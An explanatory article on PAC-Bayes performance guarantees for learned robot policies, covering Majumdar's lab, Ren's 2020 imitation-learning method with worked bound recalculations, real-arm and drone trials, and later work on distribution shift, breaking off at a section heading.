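# Allen Z. Ren's PAC-Bayes generalization guarantees for robot policies

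## The first performance guarantees for learned robot policies, 2018 to early 2020

PAC-Bayes generalization guarantees are proven upper limits on how badly a learned system will perform, on average, on cases outside its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Researchers had mostly used the theory for tasks such as labelling images, where one input leads to one output. From 2018, Anirudha Majumdar's Intelligent Robot Motion Lab at Princeton University applied it to robots, whose learned controllers turn rich sensor data into sequences of movements.

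Majumdar was then an assistant professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering. Allen Z. Ren was a graduate student in his department and Sushant Veer a postdoctoral researcher, according to Princeton Engineering's November 2020 press release, *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory*. All three studied how often a robot trained in N environments will succeed in a new one.

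Engineers could already prove some properties of robots' behaviour in unfamiliar places, but only under stronger assumptions. Robust control needs an explicit description of the uncertainty. Some navigation methods need an emergency manoeuvre that always works, such as stopping or circling, and others need wide gaps between obstacles. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) argued in *PAC-Bayes Control* that real surroundings rarely meet such geometric conditions, and that nobody knows what the equivalent condition for picking up an object would be.

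### Policies, environments and the independence assumption

A policy is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. The environment is everything outside the robot that varies from one trial to the next, such as the obstacle field, the wind or the object on the table. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in one environment, and each rollout receives a cost between 0 and 1. Often the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average cost is the failure rate.

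PAC-Bayes theory deals with distributions over policies. Before each trial, the robot draws one policy at random and runs it. The designer fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the training environments, and chooses another, the posterior, after training on them. Despite the names, the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule, and the prior need not be correct for the guarantee to hold, although a bad prior makes the guarantee weaker.

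KL divergence measures how far the posterior P has moved from the prior P₀. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of P(i) × ln[P(i)/P₀(i)] over the list, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the posterior puts more weight on policies with low prior probability.

The guarantee rests on one assumption about the world: training environments and new environments come independently from the same distribution. Nobody has to know what that distribution is. The designer needs N samples from it and a way to find the cost of any policy in each of them, either in simulation or, for tasks where failure is harmless, on the real robot. The physics can be as complicated as the simulator allows. But a robot that trained in offices and then goes to work in a forest has no guarantee at all from this theorem. (Majumdar and colleagues also derived a looser bound for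 environments that shift by a limited amount.)

### Treating a whole rollout as one prediction

In supervised learning, a program receives example inputs, picks a hypothesis that maps inputs to labels, and incurs a loss for each wrong label. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar and Goldstein, 2018) recast robot control in these terms. The environment replaces the input, and the cost replaces the loss. The hypothesis is the rollout function, which maps an environment to the full trajectory of states and actions that a given policy produces there. Majumdar and colleagues later extended this conference version.

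The proof is very short because a single evaluation of the rollout function includes every time step, collision and camera image, so the theorem for supervised learning applies unchanged. The drawback is that N counts environments, so a drone that takes a thousand pictures on one obstacle course supplies only one data point.

The basic version assumes that a policy always produces the same rollout in a given environment, and it counts any randomness, such as a random starting position, as part of the environment. Majumdar and colleagues showed that it can also handle random disturbances during a rollout, provided the designer can sample them and they do not depend on the choice of policy. The disturbances have the same distribution before and after training, so they add nothing to the KL divergence.

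### The bound in two forms

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training environments, and for N of at least 8:

true cost ≤ training cost + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

The true cost is the posterior's average cost over the whole unknown distribution of environments, so it can't be computed directly. The training cost is the average over the N training environments. The square-root term allows for the chance that those N environments were unusually easy. It grows with the KL divergence, because a posterior that has moved far from the prior to suit the training environments may have fitted their quirks. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The logarithm grows slowly with the confidence required, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 2.3 nats to the numerator.

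"With probability 0.99" (δ = 0.01) refers to the random draw of training environments, not to the robot's reliability. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own N environments and ran the same procedure, on average at most ten would get a bound below their policy's true cost, and none could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. The bound itself describes the robot's reliability, but only as an average over environments, so a guaranteed success rate of 88% does not identify which environments make up the other 12%.

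Training minimizes the square-root form because it is convenient to optimize. For the figure they publish, Majumdar and colleagues return to a tighter inequality from which the square-root form follows. It compares two failure rates p and q as if they were biased coins:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The bound, in its KL-inverse form, is then the largest q for which kl(training cost‖q) is at most (KL + ln(2√N/δ))/N. This value is in effect the highest true failure rate still compatible with the training results. The KL-inverse form helps most when failures are rare.

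Neural networks need another correction because their posterior covers infinitely many settings of the weights, so the training cost can't be computed exactly. Majumdar and colleagues draw L policies from the posterior, run each in every training environment, and average the costs. They then replace that average with a pessimistic value, the largest q for which kl(average‖q) is at most ln(2/δ′)/L, and use it as the training cost in the KL-inverse bound. Either the estimate or the bound can fail, so the final guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ − δ′. They used δ = 0.009 and δ′ = 0.001, which keeps the overall probability at 0.99.

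The correction can be large. An average training cost of 0.20 enters the bound as about 0.25 with 1,000 sampled policies and about 0.21 with 30,000.

### Fifty policies in an obstacle field

The clearest example in *PAC-Bayes Control* is a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using a depth sensor. Majumdar and colleagues gave it just 50 policies and a uniform prior, so each policy started with a probability of 1/50. They ran every policy in every training environment, recorded the costs, and then searched for the weights on the policies that minimize the bound. Because the set of policies is finite, they could do this by solving a series of convex optimization problems, which finds the true optimum.

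With 100 training environments, the bound was 0.178, a guaranteed success rate of 82.2%. To check how tight the bound was, the researchers ran the resulting policies in 100,000 new environments and estimated the true cost at 0.087. With 1,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate rose to 87.9%. With 10,000, the bound was 0.096 and the true cost was 0.083.

A hundred environments, though very little data for a proof about a robot, are enough here because the KL divergence is bounded. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, the divergence is largest when the posterior puts all its weight on one policy, and it then equals ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. The confidence term for N = 100 and δ = 0.01 is ln 2,000, about 7.6 nats, so the numerator is at most 11.5 regardless of training. The penalty in the square-root form is therefore at most 0.24, and at most 0.026 with 10,000 environments.

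At this scale, the KL-inverse form gives a noticeably tighter bound than the square-root form. With the KL divergence at its ceiling and a training cost of 0.05, the bound is 0.22 instead of 0.29. The published bound of 0.178 implies that the training cost on those 100 courses was below 0.05. The true cost was 0.087, so the robot did worse in new environments than in training, but the penalty more than covered the difference.

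Going from 100 environments to 10,000 cut the bound by almost half but hardly changed the true cost, so the extra data mostly tightened the guarantee rather than improving the robot's performance.

Majumdar and colleagues then dropped the list of 50 and let ten steering parameters vary continuously, again with 100 environments. The estimated true success rate rose from 91.3% to 92.5%, but the guaranteed rate fell from 82.2% to 77.6%. KL divergence has no upper limit for a continuous family, so a more flexible policy can perform better in practice but have a weaker guarantee.

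### Grasping and flight

Majumdar and colleagues ran a harder test on a neural network that uses a depth image to choose where a simulated robot arm should grasp an object and at what wrist angle. They took 2,000 training objects from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 three-dimensional models. A grasp counted as a success if it lifted the object more than 2 cm off the table.

A 0-or-1 cost for success or failure provides no gradient for training a network, so they trained with a substitute cost. For each object, they tried 750 grasps, picked the successful one that tolerated the largest error in wrist angle, and scored the network by how far its grasp was from that one. They used the substitute only for training, and the final bound uses the 0-or-1 cost.

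The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 objects it had never seen. Part of that gap comes from the sampling correction, since the researchers sampled only 1,000 policies. If the training cost was near 0.18, the correction accounts for about 5 percentage points of the gap, which fits their guess that more samples would have improved the bound. An identical network without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on about 78.0% of the test objects. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced overfitting as well as making the proof possible, though the comparison rests on one policy of each kind.

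The hardware test used the Parrot Swing, a small drone that is part quadrotor and part fixed-wing aircraft. Its control policy was trained on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, and the paper gives a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% (Princeton Engineering gives 88.4%). In a netted flying area with cardboard cylinders as obstacles, the drone completed 18 of 20 flights without a collision. This is encouraging, but 20 flights are too few to test the guarantee closely, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The theorem also covers courses like the simulated ones, so how well the guarantee applies to the real flights depends on how accurate the simulation was. Majumdar told the university that for a drone in a real environment even 95% "probably isn't good enough".

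### Why the prior decides whether the bound is useful

The theorem holds for any prior, but a bound of 1 or more is true of every robot and therefore worthless. A large network can easily give such a bound. If both distributions are Gaussian with an independent spread for each weight, moving the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence between them. Moving all the weights of a 14,000-weight network that far adds about 7,000 nats, and with 4,000 training environments the square-root penalty is already 0.93.

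The obvious fix is to choose a prior close to the distribution that training produces, but the designer has to choose it without looking at the environments used to compute the bound. Otherwise, the designer could train first, call the result the prior, and claim a KL divergence of zero. *PAC-Bayes Control* used simple guesses as priors. It gave the 50 policies equal weight and, for the arm, favoured grasps near the object's centre of mass.

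In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) got a better prior by training it on one part of the training environments and keeping the other part for the bound. They trained the prior with evolutionary strategies, a method that randomly perturbs the network's weights, runs the resulting policies, and shifts the distribution over weights towards those that did well. The method needs no gradients from the physics simulator.

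In their second step, they drew 50 complete networks from the trained prior, gave each a probability of 1/50, and optimized only those probabilities. As in the obstacle example, this limits the KL divergence, here to about 3.9 nats, even though one of their networks has 13,943 parameters. Most of the learning had already happened by then, on data not used to compute the bound.

Veer and Majumdar applied this to two simulated robots. A drone flew through a cluttered tunnel by repeatedly using a depth image to choose one of 25 short pre-computed flight paths, or motion primitives. A four-legged robot, the Minitaur, chose its stepping pattern every half second on slopes of up to 35 degrees. Training the drone's prior took 480 environments and about 22 hours of cloud computing, while the Minitaur's took 10 environments and two hours on a desktop machine. The table compares the bounds, which hold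 with probability 0.99, with estimates of the true costs from simulations in new environments.

| Environments used for the bound | Drone: bound | Drone: true cost | Minitaur: bound | Minitaur: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.183 |
| 2,000 | 0.230 | 0.184 | 0.219 | 0.183 |
| 4,000 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.178 |

Veer and Majumdar summed these up as guarantees of successful traversal in 75 to 80% of environments, which is too generous because their costs are graded. A drone that crashes after 9 of its 12 seconds has a cost of 0.25, and the Minitaur's cost is the fraction of a six-metre course left uncovered. An average cost of 0.2 therefore guarantees that the robot gets through about 80% of the course on average. The share of courses it finishes could be much lower, and the bound doesn't limit how much lower.

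The true costs in the table barely change as the number of training environments grows. Once Veer and Majumdar had drawn the 50 networks from the prior, more environments could tighten the guarantee but do little to improve the robot's performance, because the posterior could only assign probability to those networks. Improving performance as well as the guarantee required a better prior.

The February 2020 revision of *PAC-Bayes Control* lists the choice of prior among its directions for future work. Majumdar and colleagues suggested building in a physics model, borrowing from an existing method for the task, or learning the prior from a human expert. For learning from an expert, they now proposed imitation learning, which copies a person's behaviour directly, instead of the earlier draft's inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the person's goals from that behaviour. Ren, Veer and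 Majumdar took up that suggestion in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020).

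## Ren's 2020 method: learning from demonstrations, then training against the bound

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a network to output the action that a person took given the same sensor readings. It comes with no guarantee, because the person may have chosen actions that work on only a few objects, or the network may have copied them badly. Ren, Veer and Majumdar presented *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2020. They used behavioural cloning only to build the prior, then trained the posterior on separate environments by minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee remains valid even if the demonstrations are poor, though it can be weaker.

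### Stage one: turning demonstrations into a prior

Ren recorded demonstrations of picking up a mug by steering a simulated robot arm with a 3D computer mouse, according to Princeton Engineering. The data consisted of five grasps along the mug's rim in each of 60 environments, and collecting all 300 took about an hour.

A gripper can hold a mug at almost any point on its rim, so good grasps for the same image can be far apart, with bad ones in between, which makes the data multimodal. A network that outputs one grasp per image tends to average the examples, and the average of two grasps on opposite sides of the rim falls in the empty middle of the mug.

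*Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) proposed the conditional variational autoencoder for problems with several right answers. It trains two networks together. The encoder receives the picture and the demonstrated grasp and compresses them into a short vector of numbers, the latent variable z. The decoder receives the picture and z and is trained to reproduce the grasp. Because z can differ between demonstrations, the same picture can lead to different grasps. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary network given one quarter of a handwritten digit to complete produced a single blurry answer, while the autoencoder produced several realistic ones, sometimes of different digits.

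Training minimizes the decoder's error plus a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution of z is from a standard normal, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. This penalty is a KL divergence, separate from the one in the bound. The penalty is needed because a robot in use has no demonstrated grasp to feed to the encoder. It draws z at random from the standard normal and uses only the decoder, so the decoder must produce sensible actions for any value the robot is likely to draw.

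Ren and his co-authors then froze the decoder's weights, so that each value of z defined one complete policy. The standard normal distribution over z was therefore a distribution over policies, which they used as the prior. For mugs, policies drawn from the prior succeeded in 83.3% of new simulated environments.

In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, z represents a different span of behaviour in each task. For grasping mugs, it has ten dimensions and selects a single grasp, defined by a position and a wrist angle, which the arm carries out without further visual feedback. For pushing a box across a table, z has five dimensions and encodes a whole trajectory, although the robot still uses a depth image to correct its course five times a second. For indoor navigation, the encoder compresses three-step sequences into ten dimensions, and the robot keeps one value of z for the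 entire run.

### Stage two: adjusting 10 or 20 numbers

The posterior is also a normal distribution over z, but with its own mean and variance in each dimension. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts 20 numbers for mugs and navigation and 10 for box pushing. The prior and posterior share the decoder, so what it learned about images and movements adds nothing to the KL divergence between them. Moving all ten latent means by one prior standard deviation adds 5 nats, while moving every weight in a 14,000-weight network by the same amount would add about 7,000.

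Unlike Veer and Majumdar's posterior, which was limited to 50 networks, a normal distribution over z can be centered anywhere in the latent space, including on policies that nobody sampled beforehand. But its KL divergence no longer has an upper limit.

Ren and colleagues found that fewer than ten latent dimensions were enough to capture the variety in the demonstrations, but that too few left the second stage little room to improve. With more than 20, the autoencoder had trouble learning a well-organized latent space.

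To lower the bound, the researchers used a version of evolutionary strategies that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues developed in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011). Evolutionary strategies is also the gradient-free method behind Veer and Majumdar's prior. In each round, the algorithm tests several values of z in every training environment, then updates the means and variances. "Natural" means that the size of a step is measured by the change in the distribution rather than the change in the raw numbers. Otherwise, a shift that is harmless for a wide distribution could move a narrow one far off target.

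To reduce noise, Ren and his co-authors tried −z along with each sampled z, and estimated the gradient of the KL term from the same random samples. An exact formula exists for that gradient, but using it had dominated the noisy estimate of the cost. With 500 environments, fine-tuning took about 3 hours for mugs, 8 for pushing and 30 for navigation, all on large cloud machines.

The cost in this second stage measures whether the robot does the task, and the bound limits that same cost. A bound on how closely the robot imitates would be much less useful, because lower imitation error doesn't guarantee success. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied PAC-Bayes theory to diffusion policies, a now dominant form of imitation learning that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It bounds the error in predicting that noise. In one of its comparisons on a simulated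 task called Transport, the method cut this error from 0.062 to 0.022, but the success rate fell from 76.1% to 70.1%. On the harder ToolHang task, lower error came with a rise in success from 40.1% to 73.8%.

### Recomputing the mug guarantee

With 500 training environments, the published bound for the mug policy is 0.070, which guarantees a success rate of at least 93.0% with probability 0.99. The appendix to *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* lists the posterior's means and standard deviations, so readers can check where the 0.070 comes from. The calculation here is the writer's own.

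For a normal posterior and a standard normal prior, each latent dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the KL divergence. The ten contributions add up to about 3.7 nats, of which three dimensions supply 3.4. Fine-tuning left the other seven almost as they were. This fits the change in behaviour: policies from the prior grasp a given mug all along its rim, while policies from the posterior grasp it at nearly the same place each time.

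The confidence term is ln(2√500/0.009), or about 8.5. Adding the KL divergence brings the total to 12.2, and dividing by 500 gives a penalty of 0.0244.

The paper doesn't give the failure rate in training, so this calculation assumes it equals the 1.6% failure rate in the test environments. The correction for using 10,000 sampled policies raises 0.016 to 0.0214. The KL-inverse bound is then the largest q for which kl(0.0214‖q) is at most 0.0244. That value is 0.070, which matches the published figure. The square-root form would have given about 0.132, nearly twice as high.

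The appendix lists this posterior as trained on 1,000 environments, but that is probably a mistake. The paper reports no mug result for 1,000 environments, and the same calculation with N = 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.053. For the bound to reach 0.070, the policy would have to have failed noticeably more often in training than in testing.

How much could a better prior have helped? Very little. If the KL divergence had been zero, with the same training cost, the bound would still have been about 0.06. Most of the remaining gap comes from having only 500 environments, and with 2,000 the same policy would have a bound of about 0.042. (Used directly as a trial of the finished policy, the 500 test environments would support a limit of about 0.035.)

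Had the researchers skipped fine-tuning and certified the prior itself, its failure rate of 16.7% would have given a guaranteed success rate of only about 74%. Fine-tuning raised the guarantee to 93%, even though moving 3.7 nats away from the prior increased the penalty term in the bound.

### Results in simulation

The table gives success rates in new simulated environments before and after fine-tuning, along with the guaranteed rates. The tests used 500 environments for mugs and 2,000 for each of the other tasks.

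| Task | Demonstrations | Training environments (N) | Prior success | Guaranteed success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 300 | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Box pushing, easy | 300 | 500 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| | | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| | | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Box pushing, hard | 300 | 500 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| | | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
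| | | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Indoor navigation | 200 | 500 | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| | | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

In every row, the guaranteed rate is higher than the rate the prior achieved, and the observed rate is higher than both. The earlier grasping guarantee from Majumdar and colleagues was 70.6% with 2,000 objects. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the arm in the earlier work had to grasp many kinds of object, while this one only had to grasp mugs.

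The pushing guarantees, like those for Veer and Majumdar's robots, bound the average cost rather than the failure rate, because the cost depends on how far the box ends up from the target region.

The guarantees also cover a narrower range of new environments than readers may assume. Ren and colleagues took all the mugs from 50 models in the ShapeNet database, split the models into separate sets for demonstrations, fine-tuning and testing, and then resized them at random. The 500 training environments therefore contain resized copies of fewer than 50 shapes. They can count as independent draws of size, weight and position, but hardly as 500 independent draws from the world's mugs. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will work on other mugs, though the policy's 98.4% success rate on the test shapes is good experimental evidence that it does.

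In the navigation task, a wheeled robot had to get past one table and one chair using its front camera. The furniture came from a collection of 293 tables and 266 chairs, but every run took place in the same simulated home. The simulator moved the robot directly from one position to the next, checking for collisions but not modelling its motion. The guarantee covers new furniture arrangements in that home, but not the paper's opening example of a robot entering a house it has never seen.

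### Why variety in the prior helped

The researchers also compared two priors for navigation. Policies from one took a range of routes around the furniture, while in an example layout, policies from the other always went through a small gap on the left. The two priors performed about equally well before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the policy from the varied prior succeeded in 79.9% of test environments, compared with 70.6% for the policy from the other.

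*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* explains that a route through the small gap may have worked in the demonstration environments but fails when the gap shrinks or another piece of furniture stands behind it. If almost every sampled policy takes that route, training has no better alternative to favour. The varied prior already includes policies that go right, so fine-tuning only has to make them more likely. After fine-tuning, the posterior is also fairly narrow, and the robot consistently takes the bigger gap in that layout. The result comes from a single task, so it's weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a prior's success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful it will be.

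Variety also has a drawback. By the writer's calculation from the published means and variances, the navigation posterior is about 7.7 nats from its prior, twice as far as the mug posterior. The pushing posteriors for 1,000 environments fall between these two, at 5.4 nats for the easy task and 4.7 for the hard one.

### Trials on a real arm

The researchers next ran the mug and box policies on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. They used 25 mugs and 15 boxes and went through each set three times, with new starting positions and new draws of z.

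- The arm grasped mugs successfully in 74 of 75 trials (98.7%), against a guaranteed rate of 93.0%. The one failure was with a mug that is wider at the base than at the rim.
- It succeeded in 39 of 45 easy pushes (86.7%), against 88.8%.
- It succeeded in 36 of 45 hard pushes (80.0%), against 79.1%.

Princeton Engineering gives 93% for the easier pushes, which matches only the best of the three rounds, 14 out of 15.

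As with the earlier drone flights, the theorem covers only the simulated version of the task. A real arm has a different camera, different friction and slightly different movements, so the same policy can perform differently with the same mug. In a cabinet-handling experiment that *Physical AI* (2026) describes, a policy trained in an exact digital copy of the scene succeeded 100% of the time in simulation and 25% in reality.

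Nine of the 25 test mugs were outside the simulated range of diameters or weights, which makes the 74 successes more impressive. Three of the 15 test boxes were heavier than the 200-gram maximum in training, including one that weighed 382 grams. Some easy-pushing rounds fell short of the guarantee, and the researchers suspected imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics. The heavy boxes may also have contributed.

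The paper describes the grasping trials as validating the bound, which is too strong. At 95% confidence, 39 successes in 45 are compatible with a true success rate from 73% to 95%, and 36 in 45 with a rate from 65% to 90%. Both ranges include the guaranteed rate, so the results neither confirm nor refute the guarantees for the easy and hard pushes. Even for the mugs, the range starts at about 93%. These ranges also assume that the trials are independent, although the researchers used each object three times. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, and even 100 trials leave a margin of about 6 percentage points when the success rate is near 90%.

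### The limits of the autoencoder

Most of the difficulties that Ren and colleagues list are in the first stage. The autoencoder needed a lot of tuning and was hard to train when the demonstrations were long sequences of images. In a longer task, z would have to summarize more steps, and the images would change more. Their example is pouring water, in which the robot has to pick up a mug, tilt it and put it back on the table. They were looking into using a separate latent distribution for each stage of such a task. They also wanted to try DAgger, which keeps adding expert demonstrations while the policy is learning.

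## Extending the guarantee and predicting failures, 2021 and 2022

The 2020 mug guarantee covered only simulated mugs like those used in training, not unfamiliar objects or a real arm. It allowed up to 7% of grasps to fail and did not predict which ones would. Majumdar had told Princeton Engineering that even a 95% success rate was probably too low for a drone in real use.

### What a 99.9% guarantee would take

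Suppose a policy never fails in training. Since kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), which is almost equal to q when q is small, the KL-inverse bound becomes very simple:

bound ≈ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

The KL divergence between the mug posterior and its prior is about 3.7 nats. With that value and δ = 0.009, the bound reaches 0.001 at roughly 14,000 training environments, where the numerator is 3.7 + 10.2 = 13.9. (This calculation is the writer's own.) Even a perfect prior, with a KL divergence of zero, would still require about 10,000 environments.

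The policy would also have to be much better. The actual policy failed in 1.6% of test environments, which would mean about 220 failures in 14,000, so no amount of data could support a guarantee of 99.9% success.

Estimating the training failure rate also becomes a problem. Ren and his co-authors sampled 10,000 policies in 2020. With that many, the sampling correction raises the estimate from zero to 0.00076 even if no policy fails. That uses three quarters of the allowance and raises the number of environments required to about 500,000. Sampling a million policies would bring the number back down to about 14,500, but each policy has to run in each environment, so the designer would need to simulate more than 14 billion grasps.

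### A bound that allows for distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a robot is used in environments drawn from a different distribution than its training environments. The 2020 version of *PAC-Bayes Control* already included a robust bound for it. The ordinary bound first gives a ceiling c on the average cost in the training distribution. The designer then chooses B, the largest KL divergence that the new distribution may have from the old one, and finds the largest q for which kl(q‖c) is at most B. This q bounds the average cost in the new distribution because the KL divergence between the new and old failure rates can't exceed the divergence between the environment distributions.

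Majumdar and colleagues tested this on their simulated wheeled robot. All the obstacles on a course had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small radii were more likely in the training distribution, while every radius was equally likely in the test distribution, so test obstacles were 0.11 metres larger on average. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819 nats. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate under the shift was 80.3%, and the observed rate was about 91.8%.

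For comparison, the researchers trained another policy directly on 5,000 courses from the test distribution. It succeeded 92.1% of the time, hardly better, but its guaranteed rate was 89.0%. Allowing for the shift therefore lowered the guarantee by about 9 percentage points. By the writer's calculation, the robust guarantee would rise only to about 83% even with unlimited training environments, because the allowance for B does not shrink as N grows.

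Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had defined both distributions themselves. When a robot moves from one warehouse to another, nobody has a formula for either distribution. B can be guessed, but the guarantee then depends on that guess being right. KL divergence is also infinite whenever the new distribution includes environments that could never occur in the old one, so no finite B is large enough if a robot trained only on mugs has to pick up bowls.

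### DRAGEN: training on harder environments

In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) tried to make policies cope better with unfamiliar environments. Their method, DRAGEN, measures the shift between two distributions of environments by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the environments in one would have to move to match the other. Unlike KL divergence, this distance can be finite even when the two distributions have no environments in common.

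DRAGEN trains an autoencoder to compress each environment into a latent vector and rebuild it. In the 2020 method, a latent vector selected a behaviour, but here it describes an object. A second network predicts from that vector how badly the current policy will do. The algorithm takes the vector of an existing object, moves it in the direction that worsens the predicted performance, with a penalty for moving far, and decodes the result into a new object. A mug, for example, might get a narrower opening. The new objects join the training set, the policy trains again, and the whole cycle repeats 30 times.

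Ren and Majumdar also limited how fast the predicted cost could change across the latent space. This forces objects with very different costs to lie far apart, so distance reflects features that matter for the task, such as shape, rather than colour. They tested the limit on a pendulum that had to swing upright while its camera faced a handwritten digit. Without the limit, the pendulum did worse on all seven digits they tried.

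For grasping, they trained on 255 synthetic objects, then tested three policies from each method on a real arm with 40 household objects. DRAGEN's policies succeeded in 116 of 120 attempts. Policies trained with domain randomization, which here added objects assembled at random from simple shapes, succeeded in 108, and policies trained with no added objects succeeded in 101. Each method was tested on the same 40 objects three times, so the 120 attempts are not independent trials, but every DRAGEN policy succeeded more often than any policy from the other two methods.

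The improvement came without a formal guarantee because the theory behind DRAGEN requires a cost that varies smoothly with the environment, and the simulated outcome of a grasp does not. Ren and Majumdar therefore used a predicted cost, and their worst-case bound applies only to that prediction. They have no bound on the predictor's error for newly generated objects, so the worst-case bound does not limit how often the arm will actually drop an object.

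### Priors from synthetic environments

In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) used artificial environments to construct the prior. The generalization bound remains valid even if those environments are inaccurate.

For mugs, their artificial environments were hollow cylinders of random size. They generated 50 sets of 50 cylinders and trained one policy on each set. The prior gave the 50 policies equal probability, and the posterior adjusted those probabilities using the 500 mugs from the 2020 work. As in Veer and Majumdar's method, using only 50 policies limited the KL divergence. Because the prior came from generated cylinders, every mug could count towards the bound, whereas Veer and Majumdar had to set aside some of their training environments for the prior.

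The guaranteed success rate rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, though some of that gain probably has little to do with cylinders. With only 50 policies, the training cost can be computed exactly, and removing the sampling correction from the 2020 calculation would by itself raise the guarantee to about 93.9%. The policies also used the same network that Ren had trained on human demonstrations, and the new method only chose values for its latent variable. In 30 attempts to pick up mugs with a real arm, using 10 mugs, the policies succeeded 29 times. The paper presents this as validation, but the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%.

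The method made more difference for a simulated drone in an obstacle-filled tunnel. The table compares it with Veer and Majumdar's approach when both methods had the same total number of courses from the target distribution.

| Target courses | Earlier bound | New bound | Earlier true cost | New true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 0.298 | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.138 |
| 1,480 | 0.260 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.138 |
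| 4,480 | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.139 |

These results came from synthetic courses with 30 obstacles, although the target courses had only 23. Bounds generally improved as Agarwal and colleagues added obstacles to the synthetic courses, which fits DRAGEN's premise that harder training environments help. Because the cost is graded, as with Veer and Majumdar's drone, the 83.2% in the last bound is the average share of a flight completed, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as the share of new environments the drone is guaranteed to get through. The target environments are also simulated, although they call them "real-world", so the guarantee applies only in simulation.

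In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), Hsu, Ren and colleagues added a stage between simulation and real-world use. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the robot first learns several ways to reach a target in simulation, each selected by a latent variable, and these skills supply the prior. In the "Lab" stage, it trains in a new set of environments and learns which skills suit them, and the researchers use PAC-Bayes theory to certify the resulting posterior. They then tested a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces.

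The design is close to Ren's 2020 method but uses skills from reinforcement learning instead of human demonstrations. The guarantee applies to the Lab environments, which should be closer than the original simulation to the settings where the robot will be used. It extends to real rooms only if the Lab environments come from the same distribution as those rooms.

### Detecting that the environments have changed

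A robot can still check whether its guarantee appears to hold when nobody knows in advance how much the new environments will differ. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the PAC-Bayes bound for this check. If a policy fails clearly more often than its bound allows, the environments have probably become harder.

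The ordinary bound limits the average over a distribution of policies, so checking it would mean running many policies in the new environments. The researchers instead used a "derandomized" bound, which applies to one policy drawn from the posterior. This bound uses the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence and is looser. With 500 training environments and 99% confidence, the confidence term rises from about 8.4 to 19.7. Their mug policy had a bound of 0.10.

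After n trials in new environments, their confidence-interval method raises an alarm if

average cost − √[ ln(1/δ′) / 2n ] > bound

The square root allows for bad luck in the trials. In the mug experiments, the researchers allowed a 1% chance that the bound itself was wrong and a 4% chance of misleading trials, which limits false alarms to 5%. By the writer's calculation, three failures in three attempts are enough to set off the alarm, and so are three in four. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the method raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and three on the real arm. (The 5% limit applies to a single check on a batch of fixed size. A robot that checked after every trial could exceed it.)

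A similar test can declare that conditions are no harder than in training, with its own limit on errors. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown". Designers can set the two limits separately. For a dangerous task, they might accept many false alarms so that they rarely mistake harder conditions for familiar ones.

The method uses only cost, so it ignores changes that do not affect the task. In one drone simulation, the researchers put four obstacles on each course, which left the average cost almost unchanged. Two standard detectors that use the policy network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test batches as unfamiliar, while the PAC-Bayes method flagged 0.1%. The method can also detect changes that the sensors miss. Wind from a fan did not change a real drone's depth images, but at the strongest setting, about 5 metres per second, ten flights were enough for the method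 to raise an alarm.

Detection is less sensitive to moderate changes. When the real drone flew ten courses with narrower gaps between obstacles, neither of the paper's two detection methods reached the 95% confidence needed for an alarm. A greater weakness is that both methods rely on costs the robot has already incurred. The arm had failed to pick up several bowls by the time they triggered an alarm, and a drone could crash several times before triggering one. Farid and colleagues suggested using predicted costs instead, so that the robot would not have to fail first.

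### Predicting failure during a run

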